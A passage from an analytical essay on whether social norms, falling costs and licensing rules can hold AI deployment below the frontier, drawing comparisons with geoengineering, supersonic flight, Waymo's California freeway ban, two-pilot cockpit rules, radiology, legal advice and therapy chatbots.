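Blinding lasers come closest, and they are a weapon for which armies had many substitutes.

### Who would have kept the gains

AI Impacts' main doubt about these cases is whether anyone could have captured much of the value. Society might have gained a trillion dollars, but V, the share that would have gone to the actor who had to decide, may have been small.

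For geoengineering, AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain about $10 billion a year beyond what its existing climate policies achieve. That is between 0.1 and 1% of the estimated global benefit. At the higher cost estimate of $10 billion to $20 billion a year, the program could use up most or all of that gain. Other actors had even less reason to proceed. A coastal city could build levees for the same money or less, and an oil company would risk a backlash in its most important markets. With so little to gain, even mild disapproval could be enough to stop them, so the case doesn't show that a norm can hold back a technology worth a trillion dollars to whoever deploys it.

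Similarly, many people would have lived if vaccines had arrived two months sooner, but demand was not changing quickly enough for Pfizer or Moderna to earn much more by being early.

Lack of profit may not fully explain why these technologies were held back. Drug companies spend billions of dollars a year on trials, so faster challenge trials would have saved them money. Governments also fund solar panels and medical research partly to secure benefits that no company can capture. Yet they did not push harder for challenge trials or geoengineering research, which is some evidence that norms and fear of blame affected them. It is weaker evidence about private companies with a profitable product.

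Companies can sell AI at a profit. AI Impacts expects developers to capture its value more easily than with nuclear power or geoengineering, and cites Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI. AI Impacts is less sure how AI compares with new drugs, which can also be sold at a profit but are often delayed for years by regulators.

### Features that favored restraint

In Maas's survey, states and companies more often held back on their own when a technology took a long time to develop, its payoff was uncertain, and nothing along the way was profitable. They were also more likely to hold back if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. He finds all of these features absent or weaker in AI. The most important difference is probably that AI developers can sell each model while they build the next, whereas geoengineering brings its investors no return until somebody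 pays for cooling. His judgment about public dislike is the most likely to be out of date, because he published it in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT was released. Maas also thinks AI lacks many of the features that made coordinated bans on weapons possible.

AI Impacts drew its own lessons from challenge trials, geoengineering and nuclear power, and was uncertain about several of them.

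| What helped restraint | Does AI have it? |
|---|---|
| A small research community could make a topic taboo | Probably not, since many people have already built careers in AI |
| Regulators could tell when someone broke the rules | Less so, since training an AI model can look like updating a search engine |
| Harm grew with the number of units, so partial limits helped | Perhaps not, since one powerful system might endanger the world |
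| Limits on use slowed development | Very uncertain, since dangerous systems may need little deployment |
| Regulators took the blame for harm and got no credit for benefits | Possibly, if governments create such regulators |
| Nobody could capture most of the value | Probably not |

AI Impacts is most confident that social norms can carry over from other technologies to AI. If people saw building AI in violation of regulations the way they see building an unlicensed nuclear reactor, few companies would risk it. But such a norm only helps enforce regulations, which still have to be written, and it works only where people share it. Nuclear plants, for example, are far more acceptable in France than in Italy.

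High costs could also help by limiting the number of actors. In 2023 AI Impacts expected human-level AI to be expensive enough to exclude most actors, but not so expensive that only the largest countries could build it. Geoengineering has a similar cost barrier, but the price of computing falls faster than the price of aircraft.

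## Whether cost can limit the AI that people use

The strongest AI models cost several times as much as ordinary ones, but the price of a given level of AI capability has recently been falling by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the price of a capability that costs 5 to 7 times as much as an ordinary model would fall to the ordinary model's current price in about a year. By contrast, a supersonic trip still takes about 5 to 7 times as much fuel as a subsonic one, half a century after Concorde entered service. Cost could hold AI at a fixed level only if prices stopped falling or users lost interest in more capable models.

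### Which cost resembles Concorde's fuel

AI has three kinds of cost. A developer pays to train a model, somebody pays for the computation each time it runs, and an employer pays to fit it into work, for example by connecting it to company files and having staff check its output.

The cost of training a model is like the cost of developing Concorde. It can be enormous, but the developer pays it once and can spread it over every user. The cost of running the model is like the cost of fuel, because it recurs with every task and does not shrink when more people use the model. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, makes the same distinction between training and running costs.

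The cost of fitting AI into work is mostly people's time, so it doesn't fall with the price of computing. Suppose a task takes $10 of computation and $40 of an employee's time to set up and check. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the total only falls from $50 to $41. But if a stronger model halves the employee's time, the employer could pay three times as much for the model and still spend $50 in total. The cost of people's time can slow the adoption of AI in general while making the strongest models more attractive.

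Spending data suggest that people's time is still a large part of the cost of using AI. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. It shows that businesses' AI use follows the same weekly pattern as their spending on company cards and drops sharply at weekends, so people apparently still direct most of it. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), by Ramp's economist, reports that the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the top 1% spent a median of about $10,200. Most firms could afford more than $16 per employee a month, so the price of running a model is probably not what limits their use.

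### What the strongest models cost now

Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. The prices of the two Claude models from November come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and the price of OpenAI's strongest model comes from *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The June prices come from *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026).

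| Model | Text the model reads | Text the model writes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | November 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | June 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.20 | $4.10 | June 2026 |
| Mistral Large | $0.50 | $1.50 | June 2026 |

The strongest models cost 8 to 27 times as much per output token as the three cheapest models here, but their prices are also falling. *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026) describes a price war in which Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at 20% less than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price as Fable 5.2.

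The price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task, because some models need far fewer tokens than others. Franzen gives average costs from FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a model's changes to a real software project are good enough to accept. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its "high" effort setting. Opus 5.5, which is half the price per token, cost $12.82 per task at its maximum setting and scored almost the same. At its own maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than it had at a cheaper setting.

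### How long a price penalty lasts

Suppose a capability costs k times what a user would pay for it, and its cost falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs k ÷ g^t times what the user would pay. It becomes affordable when that ratio reaches 1, so

t = ln(k) ÷ ln(g)

If the cost of an AI capability falls by a factor of 6 each year (g = 6), a capability that is 5 times too expensive becomes affordable in about 11 months, and one that is 7 times too expensive in about 13 months. Those multiples are similar to the fuel penalty for supersonic flight.

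*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the sixfold rate, which applies to training. It uses 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, then estimates how much less computation developers needed each year to train a model to a given level. The central estimate is a factor of 6, with a range from 1 to 50. At a factor of 1, efficiency does not improve and the penalty never disappears. Users also pay for running a model, and running costs may not fall as fast as training costs.

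*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplied model prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on three tests, in science, mathematics and software engineering. It then estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among the models that offered the best value. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but it compared prices per token, which makes a model look cheap even if it writes ten times as much to reach an answer.

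*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports a slower decline, with list prices per token halving in 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-range ones. The table applies the formula to all these rates.

| What is falling | Yearly factor (g) | Years if 5 times too expensive | Years if 7 times | Years if 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a mathematics score | 11.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
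| Computation needed for training | 6 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Cost of a science score | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Cost of a software score | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Running cost, from better algorithms alone | 3 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| List price, economy models | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| List price, mid-range models | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 10.3 |
| Running cost, from cheaper hardware alone | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 12.9 |

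Based on the measured running prices, the penalty lasts 8 to 15 months, close to the estimate from the training figure. The software estimate is weak because it rests on 13 price points and its margin of error includes the possibility that prices rose. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also found that better algorithms reduced the computation needed for running and training at similar rates. Du's slower figures understate how fast the cost of a given capability has fallen, because this year's economy models are better than last year's.

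A large cost penalty delays affordability by less than its size suggests. If costs fall at a constant rate, a capability that is 100 times too expensive takes less than three times as long to become affordable as one that is 7 times too expensive. In the science test, Gundlach and colleagues also found that costs fell fastest for the highest range of scores, which matters most to the argument. The cost of reaching that range fell by a factor of 31 a year, compared with 1.7 for the lowest range.

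Test scores probably exaggerate the decline in cost. Developers train many cheap models to imitate stronger ones, and Epoch AI notes that such models do disproportionately well on tests and seem more brittle elsewhere. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025 a model needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems, and in December a newer model needed about 5 million to solve the same share. The newer model's tokens were more expensive, so the total cost fell by a factor of 3 in eight months, equivalent to a factor of about 5 a year.

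The strongest model will probably always cost more than a basic one, just as a supersonic aircraft costs more than a subsonic one built in the same year. But a user who can't afford today's strongest model can expect to buy its equivalent cheaply in a year or two, whereas airline passengers have waited fifty years and still can't buy Concorde's speed at the price of an ordinary ticket.

### Newer capabilities use more computation

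The calculation assumes that the user wants a particular capability and that its cost is already falling. The opposing argument is that each new capability starts out more expensive than the last. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of setting a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test, while the cost of matching old records fell sharply.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has offered an explanation that Epoch AI summarizes and disputes. Developers now improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards success. Ord argues that this mostly teaches models to make good use of longer outputs, which users must pay for every time. He cites OpenAI's charts for its o1 model, in which using 100 times more computation to run the model raised its score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times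 more for reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At about half the gain for each hundredfold increase, training would need about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from running the model with 100 times more. If Ord is right, developers will keep shifting expense from training, whose cost all users share, to running models, which each user must pay for separately.

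Epoch AI accepts that running costs can be high at first but doubts that they stay high. It imagines an AI model that could copy the website of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the same job would cost $500 two years later. If they fell fivefold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, it would cost $2,000. Epoch AI also considers the comparison with training poorly supported, because OpenAI left the numbers off the charts' horizontal axes and developers have probably improved their methods since then.

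Agents raise the cost of a task further. The consultancy Gartner (2026) estimates that they need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, and expects developers to keep some of the savings from cheaper computing. It forecasts that running a model with a trillion parameters will cost developers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025, which could mean that costs fall by a factor of only about 1.6 a year. But that forecast is for a model of constant size, and developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from smaller models. If costs fall at the science-test rate, even a thirtyfold increase in tokens would delay affordability by about two years.

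Rising costs at the frontier do more damage than any single penalty, because the penalty grows with each new model. Suppose a user can just afford the strongest model today and has a fixed budget. If the starting cost of the strongest model grows by a factor of h a year, the model released in year s will cost h^s times the budget. The user then has to wait

s × ln(h) ÷ ln(g)

years for it. With h at 3 and g at 5.3, the strongest model of year 3 starts at 27 times the budget and becomes affordable about two years later. The user gets each new capability eventually, but advances at only 60% of the frontier's speed. With h at 18, that falls to 37%.

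The result is a *moving lag* that grows longer but never becomes a *fixed limit* as long as g stays above 1. The 37% and 60% are rough because the estimates of h come from only a few record-setting models. Both figures are also calculated assuming that budgets don't grow, although firms have been willing to spend more as models became more useful.

Cost could set a fixed limit only if running costs had a minimum. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't be a capable general agent, however well a developer trains it, but does not estimate that size. This is the closest AI equivalent to the extra drag on a supersonic aircraft. Once models reached that size, further savings would have to come from running them more efficiently or from cheaper hardware. Cheaper hardware alone would take five and a half years to eliminate a sevenfold cost penalty. The limit would be permanent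 only if hardware also stopped getting cheaper and the remaining cost was more than the work was worth.

### Chips, power and borrowed money

Developers can also run short of chips and electricity. In May, VentureBeat (2026) named limited computing capacity as one of the main threats to Anthropic, which had just passed OpenAI in the number of American businesses paying for its products. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes rising energy prices and uncertainty about how quickly companies can build data centers.

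A shortage mostly causes a delay. If it doubled the price of computing, it would double k for every capability, which adds five months at the science-test rate. Even if the number of chips stopped growing, better algorithms would let the same chips do about three times as much work each year. Chips and power could set a fixed limit only if their supply stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving. A fixed supply of chips might help stop the improvement in algorithms, since researchers need chips to test new ones.

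A chip shortage would have a larger effect on who gets the strongest models. A developer with too few chips would sell to the customers who pay most. Gundlach and colleagues warn that access could become concentrated among organizations with large budgets, whereas many consumers can now use the best models. The deployment gap would then be wide for the public and narrow for a few companies.

Much of the money for chips and data centers is borrowed. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that large technology firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is over twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is more likely to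 spread to others. Interest rates on borrowing have risen, and the Bank thinks AI companies' own demand for capital may be part of the reason.

If lenders withdrew, developers would build fewer data centers and train fewer large models. The frontier would then advance more slowly, and the deployment gap would probably narrow as cheaper models caught up. The models already trained would still exist, and a company that bought a data center from a bankrupt owner would not have to recover the original construction cost. High running costs might still keep those models out of use, as they ended Concorde's service even though the airlines had acquired the aircraft cheaply.

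If investors are now paying part of AI's running costs, prices would jump when they stopped. But subsidies from the best-known developers can't fully explain falling prices. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. The cost of a given score on those models still fell by a factor of about 4.6 a year in science and 4.7 in mathematics.

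### How much use goes to the strongest models

Airline passengers mostly preferred cheap tickets to speed, and some AI customers have similarly chosen cheaper models over better ones. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, it was the best model on the market and cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that in Fable 5's first month, the model made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent there. The paper concludes that businesses had reached the limit of what they would pay. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) adds that some companies had made cheaper models the default for their staff.

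The results are different for a broader group of strong models. The table combines figures from Ramp, Star-Telegram and the investor Tomasz Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* (2026), which uses data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models. Each source defines the strongest models differently.

| Source | Period | Strongest models' share of tokens | Share of spending |
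|---|---|---|---|
| Star-Telegram | June 2025 | Not given | 5.7% |
| Star-Telegram | April 2026 | 45.8% | 55.9% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | 45% | Not given |
| Kharazian | October 2026 | Not given | 69.5% |
| Tunguz | November 2025 to May 2026 | About 16% | Not given |

Tunguz's figure is the outlier partly because OpenRouter's data exclude what customers buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as he acknowledges. Tokens are also an incomplete measure of demand. On a similar service run by Vercel (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share of tokens jumped from under 1% to 17% in May 2026, but its share of spending stayed near 1%, while Anthropic's was 65%. The data firm YipitData found that large companies that buy AI through cloud providers were moving more of their use to high-end models in early 2026.

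Even the lowest of these shares is far above that of supersonic flight, which never reached 1% of air travel. Ramp's customers include many technology companies, so its figures probably overstate demand in the wider economy. Consumer demand is harder to judge. Most of the AI tools consumers use are free or nearly free (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), so few consumers have had to decide how much a stronger model is worth to them.

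Businesses can choose a different model for each task, and many tasks don't need a strong one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) explains that small and medium-sized models match the strongest on simple sorting, extracting facts and short answers, and fall behind mainly on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist subjects. For the simple tasks, V, the extra value of a stronger model, is close to zero and will stay there. Capability in these uses could stay fixed for decades without depriving users of anything they want.

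The choice is less obvious in medicine. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 14.5% higher than an open-weight model called GLM-5.1 but cost 5.5 times as much to run, a penalty about as large as the fuel penalty for supersonic flight. Running Claude on the whole test still cost only $20.68, which a hospital might well pay for slightly better decisions. Supersonic passengers had to pay thousands of dollars to save three hours.

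Researchers disagree about how much price matters to AI buyers. Tunguz takes the slow uptake of Fable 5 as evidence that buyers are sensitive to price. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5 to 0.7% more. But the study compared different models, and expensive models are usually better, so it can't show what would happen if a developer cut the price of one model.

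Demand for the strongest models is also concentrated among a few heavy users. Kharazian reports that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, and that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers. Customer service grew from 0.8% of spending in June to 13.3% in October, but he expects this work to rely on cheaper, faster models. If the few heavy users stopped paying for improvements, developers would find it harder to finance the next model, and progress at the frontier would slow.

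Customers who choose cheaper models still get more capability every year. Tunguz found that the six models that handled most of OpenRouter's traffic in August 2026 had about 77% of the best model's score on a general capability index, at 2.5% of Fable 5's price. The best score had risen from 37 to 63 since the previous November, so the popular cheap models averaged about 49, well above the best model available nine months earlier.

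## Rules that limit AI in particular uses

Falling prices do little to weaken a law that requires a license or human involvement. A hospital can run a model on a chest scan for almost nothing and still need a doctor to sign the report. Several fields have such rules, mostly where mistakes can injure people. These rules are the closest parallel in AI to the ban on overland supersonic flight.

### Driverless cars on freeways

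On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from running its driverless taxis on the state's freeways. The department found that the taxis posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Three of them had driven into a closed section of Route 101 on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Another had apparently tried to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

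Waymo then stopped freeway rides in other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Its taxis kept running on city streets, where Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports they were giving more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo has a much better overall safety record than human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) gives the distance as 271 million miles. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo's cars had about 185 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had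 about 1,025.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found a smaller difference using another measure. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Hughes objects that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers (*IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, 2026).

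An average over all roads can hide a rare failure in one setting. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, but a car that enters a closed lane still endangers the people working there. If Waymo's freeway driving were otherwise as safe as its average, the ban would probably cause some injuries, because some passengers would travel in human-driven cars instead. The DMV is unlikely to be blamed for those injuries. But it did have a specific reason to act. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and Holt (2026) reports in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that they resumed in late July. The same failure recurred just over three months later.

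The binding term of the deployment condition here is R, in the form of a license. The DMV added the restriction to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo therefore cannot lawfully run driverless cars on a California freeway at any price, while its costs on city streets haven't changed.

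The DMV's restriction is a *proxy rule* like the FAA's speed limit, since it bans all driverless freeway travel to keep cars out of construction zones. But the FAA gave manufacturers no standard they could meet to end its ban. The DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, so a *moving lag* is more likely than a *fixed limit*.

Waymo also needs the consent of a second regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which sets the conditions for charging passengers. The DMV let the company expand to more of the state, including San Diego and Sacramento, on November 21, 2025, according to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*. The CPUC approved the updated passenger safety plan for the larger area almost nine months later, on August 14, 2026 (CPUC, 2026). Waymo accounted for some of that time because it did not finish the plan until January.

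California can place limited restrictions on driverless cars. New rules let local emergency officials temporarily close an area to them, and a company that violates a closure may have its permit restricted or suspended (Sierra Daily News). The state can also stop a company from operating driverless cars, as it did when Cruise, a former Waymo rival, lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing (California State Assembly). A regulator that can close one type of road has less reason to take away a whole permit, so the rest of the service can keep growing.

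### The second pilot

An Airbus A350 has taxied, taken off and landed by itself while two pilots held their hands over the controls, as a photograph in Flyer shows. European rules still require two pilots on every commercial jet and on any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Airliners once also carried radio operators, navigators and flight engineers, but airlines stopped employing them as equipment took over their work.

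Manufacturers want to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, while the other sleeps. According to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*, Airbus and Dassault pressed for the change, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considered allowing it as early as 2027. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency has since delayed its decision by three years.

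EASA also paid for a study of the proposal. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators. They tested a concept in which one pilot was alone for up to 150 minutes, and found problems with replacing each of the second pilot's main functions.

| What the second pilot does | Findings on flying without one |
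|---|---|
| Notices if the other pilot falls ill | A colleague takes about 90 seconds on average, and sensors are less reliable, especially when a pilot is only partly impaired |
| Checks decisions | No system can check all of them. In one test, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned |
| Helps in an emergency | A pilot who has just woken may be impaired for up to 35 minutes, and most pilots found it hard to follow a rule that made them wait before helping |
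| Takes over during toilet breaks | Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between breaks, which is less than the longest period alone |

Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that flying with one pilot for part of the flight is as safe as flying with two throughout. They did not find that it is more dangerous. They could not judge how well some of the systems supporting the lone pilot would work, because manufacturers had not given them the details. The rule puts the burden of proof on manufacturers, so missing evidence counts against them.

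EASA accepted the conclusion and wants new cockpit technology to prove its value on ordinary two-pilot flights first. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is also moving toward specific requirements for AI. Testing on two-pilot flights produces evidence without putting passengers at extra risk, but it can't show directly how one pilot would cope alone. If better technology also makes two-pilot crews safer, and EASA compares lone pilots with those improved crews, the required level of safety will rise. Like ALARA for nuclear plants, the two-pilot rule could then last for decades.

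The two-pilot rule also limits AI by requiring humans in the cockpit, but relaxing it may save little. The savings would come mainly from long flights that now need three or four pilots and could manage with two. Rutten and colleagues expect no such savings unless regulators also relax the limits on pilots' working hours, and they found no sign of plans to do so. The rule is therefore weak evidence that regulation can hold back something very profitable.

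Unions would fight any change. The International Transport Workers' Federation joined a campaign by pilots' unions in December 2026, and its announcement, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, accuses manufacturers and airlines of putting costs before safety. IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, has told the United Nations aviation agency that automation can't compensate for a missing pilot. The unions have their members' jobs at stake, but the simulator results support much of their case.

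In the United States, the FAA tightened a similar rule in September 2026, when it withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports that the agency cited safety and widespread violations of the exemption's conditions. Within a month the FAA was considering another way to permit such flights, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*.

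### Radiology

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's essay that year in *Works in Progress*.

The models can be very good at narrow tasks. MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with a system in which AI sorted the scans by risk, two radiologists read those with the highest risk, and one read the rest. The researchers reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that radiologists using AI detected 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so the trial did not test AI on its own. Mousa also notes that a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage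 points at a hospital that did not supply its training data.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared hundreds of AI products for radiology, about three quarters of all the AI medical devices on its list. Nearly all of them assist a doctor. Federal law requires a qualified physician to interpret mammograms. The best-known exception in medical imaging is a system that detects eye disease in people with diabetes, which the FDA authorized in 2018 to give a result without a specialist.

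Clearance does not mean anyone pays for a product. In a study in *NEJM AI*, Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims from 2018 to 2023 and found that only two uses of AI, for coronary artery disease and diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims. Hospitals can use AI without billing for it separately, so claims understate its use, but they do show how rarely it brings in revenue of its own.

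Suppose an insurer pays $50 for a radiologist to read a scan, and AI software costs $5 a scan. A hospital that uses both still receives $50, so it loses money unless the software saves at least $5 of the radiologist's time. If the insurer paid the same $50 for a reading by software alone, the hospital could save most of the radiologist's pay. The insurer's payment terms keep V low for software that assists a radiologist, and the requirement that a physician be involved rules out the more profitable option of using software alone. Changing only one of these would have a limited effect. Liability adds to pL, because the maker or the hospital would be responsible for a missed cancer if no radiologist had read the scan.

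### Legal advice and therapy

American states generally allow only licensed lawyers to advise people on their legal cases. In 2023 the start-up DoNotPay planned to have AI use an earpiece to tell a defendant in traffic court what to say. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials warned that he could go to jail. The Federal Trade Commission later made the company pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without evidence that it performed as well as a human lawyer.

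Lawyers may use AI, and courts have fined some of them for citing cases that a chatbot invented. So R binds a company that wants to sell legal advice without a lawyer, while pL makes lawyers check what AI writes for them. Regulators can also license an AI service. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorized Garfield AI, a firm that uses a language model to recover small debts. Clients must approve each step, the model may not propose case law, and named solicitors remain responsible for the work.

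Some evidence supports therapy chatbots. In a 2025 Dartmouth College trial with 210 adults, participants with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot reported a 51% average reduction in symptoms. The comparison group was people on a waiting list, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot works as well as a therapist.

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may still use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. Federal rules can stop a product without banning it. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder blamed the cost of meeting the FDA's requirements. R is again the binding term, through licensing in Illinois and the cost of approval for Woebot.

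### The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offered a general explanation for such delays in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, and diffusion, in which organizations change how they work to use those products. They argue that diffusion takes decades, so AI will transform the economy slowly even if models improve quickly.

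They expect safety-critical uses to spread most slowly. Their main evidence is a review of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Almost all relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. Newer methods are harder to test and explain, and can fail in unexpected ways. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it, although its developer had reported good results.

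Organizations can be slow to make use of new technology even where safety is not an issue. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because their owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Driverless cars fit this account well. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and 17 years later Waymo still can't use California's freeways. But it provides half a million rides a week, which is a lot for a safety-critical technology. The essay's argument supports the view that deployment trails the frontier by decades but keeps advancing, and it gives little reason to expect a fixed limit.

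Law may also cause less of the delay than these fields suggest. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) used a public database of incidents and a survey of people who build AI to study why organizations abandon AI systems.

| Reason | 91 abandoned systems in the database | 17 projects in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Complaints or resistance | 45 | 8 |
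| Legal concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Technical and development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Company strategy and priorities | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, skills or time | 4 | 9 |

The database mostly covers systems that had already caused controversy, and organizations had deployed 85% of them before giving them up. The survey includes projects that never got that far, and legal concerns contributed to abandoning only one. But its cases came from just 28 people, and five of the 17 projects went ahead although the respondents thought they should not have. It also cannot include systems nobody proposed because the law clearly ruled them out. Some abandoned systems came back in another form or place. Uber, for example, suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and later resumed testing in Pittsburgh.

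### Objections and revisions

*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by Scott Alexander and the forecasters of the AI Futures Project, argues that AI is already spreading quickly in the fields that Narayanan and Kapoor expected to adopt it slowly. Doctors and lawyers began using chatbots at work without waiting for their employers to redesign anything. This is a good objection to the evidence from older prediction software, which organizations had to buy and install. It is a weaker objection to the argument about safety, because a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision.

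A more fundamental objection is that sufficiently capable AI, unlike electric motors, could do the work needed for its own adoption by redesigning workflows, running tests and preparing applications to regulators. That could shorten delays from paperwork and reorganization, but not the time needed to observe rare accidents on real roads.

In a September 2025 guide to their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to critics that "normal" did not mean unimportant or predictable, and that making a feature available is different from people using it. Their example was OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Almost a year after the first release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users used one on a given day. That share rose to 7% within days once GPT-5 began to choose the reasoning model automatically, according to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A lag that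 comes from users' habits can therefore shrink quickly when a developer changes a default.

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk* with several people who wrote *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid progress. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly all the work that people do, and that AI that capable would not be normal if it arrived and companies deployed it soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis therefore predicts slow diffusion for systems like today's, but it does not imply that the same obstacles would hold back much stronger ones.

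### Europe's postponed rules

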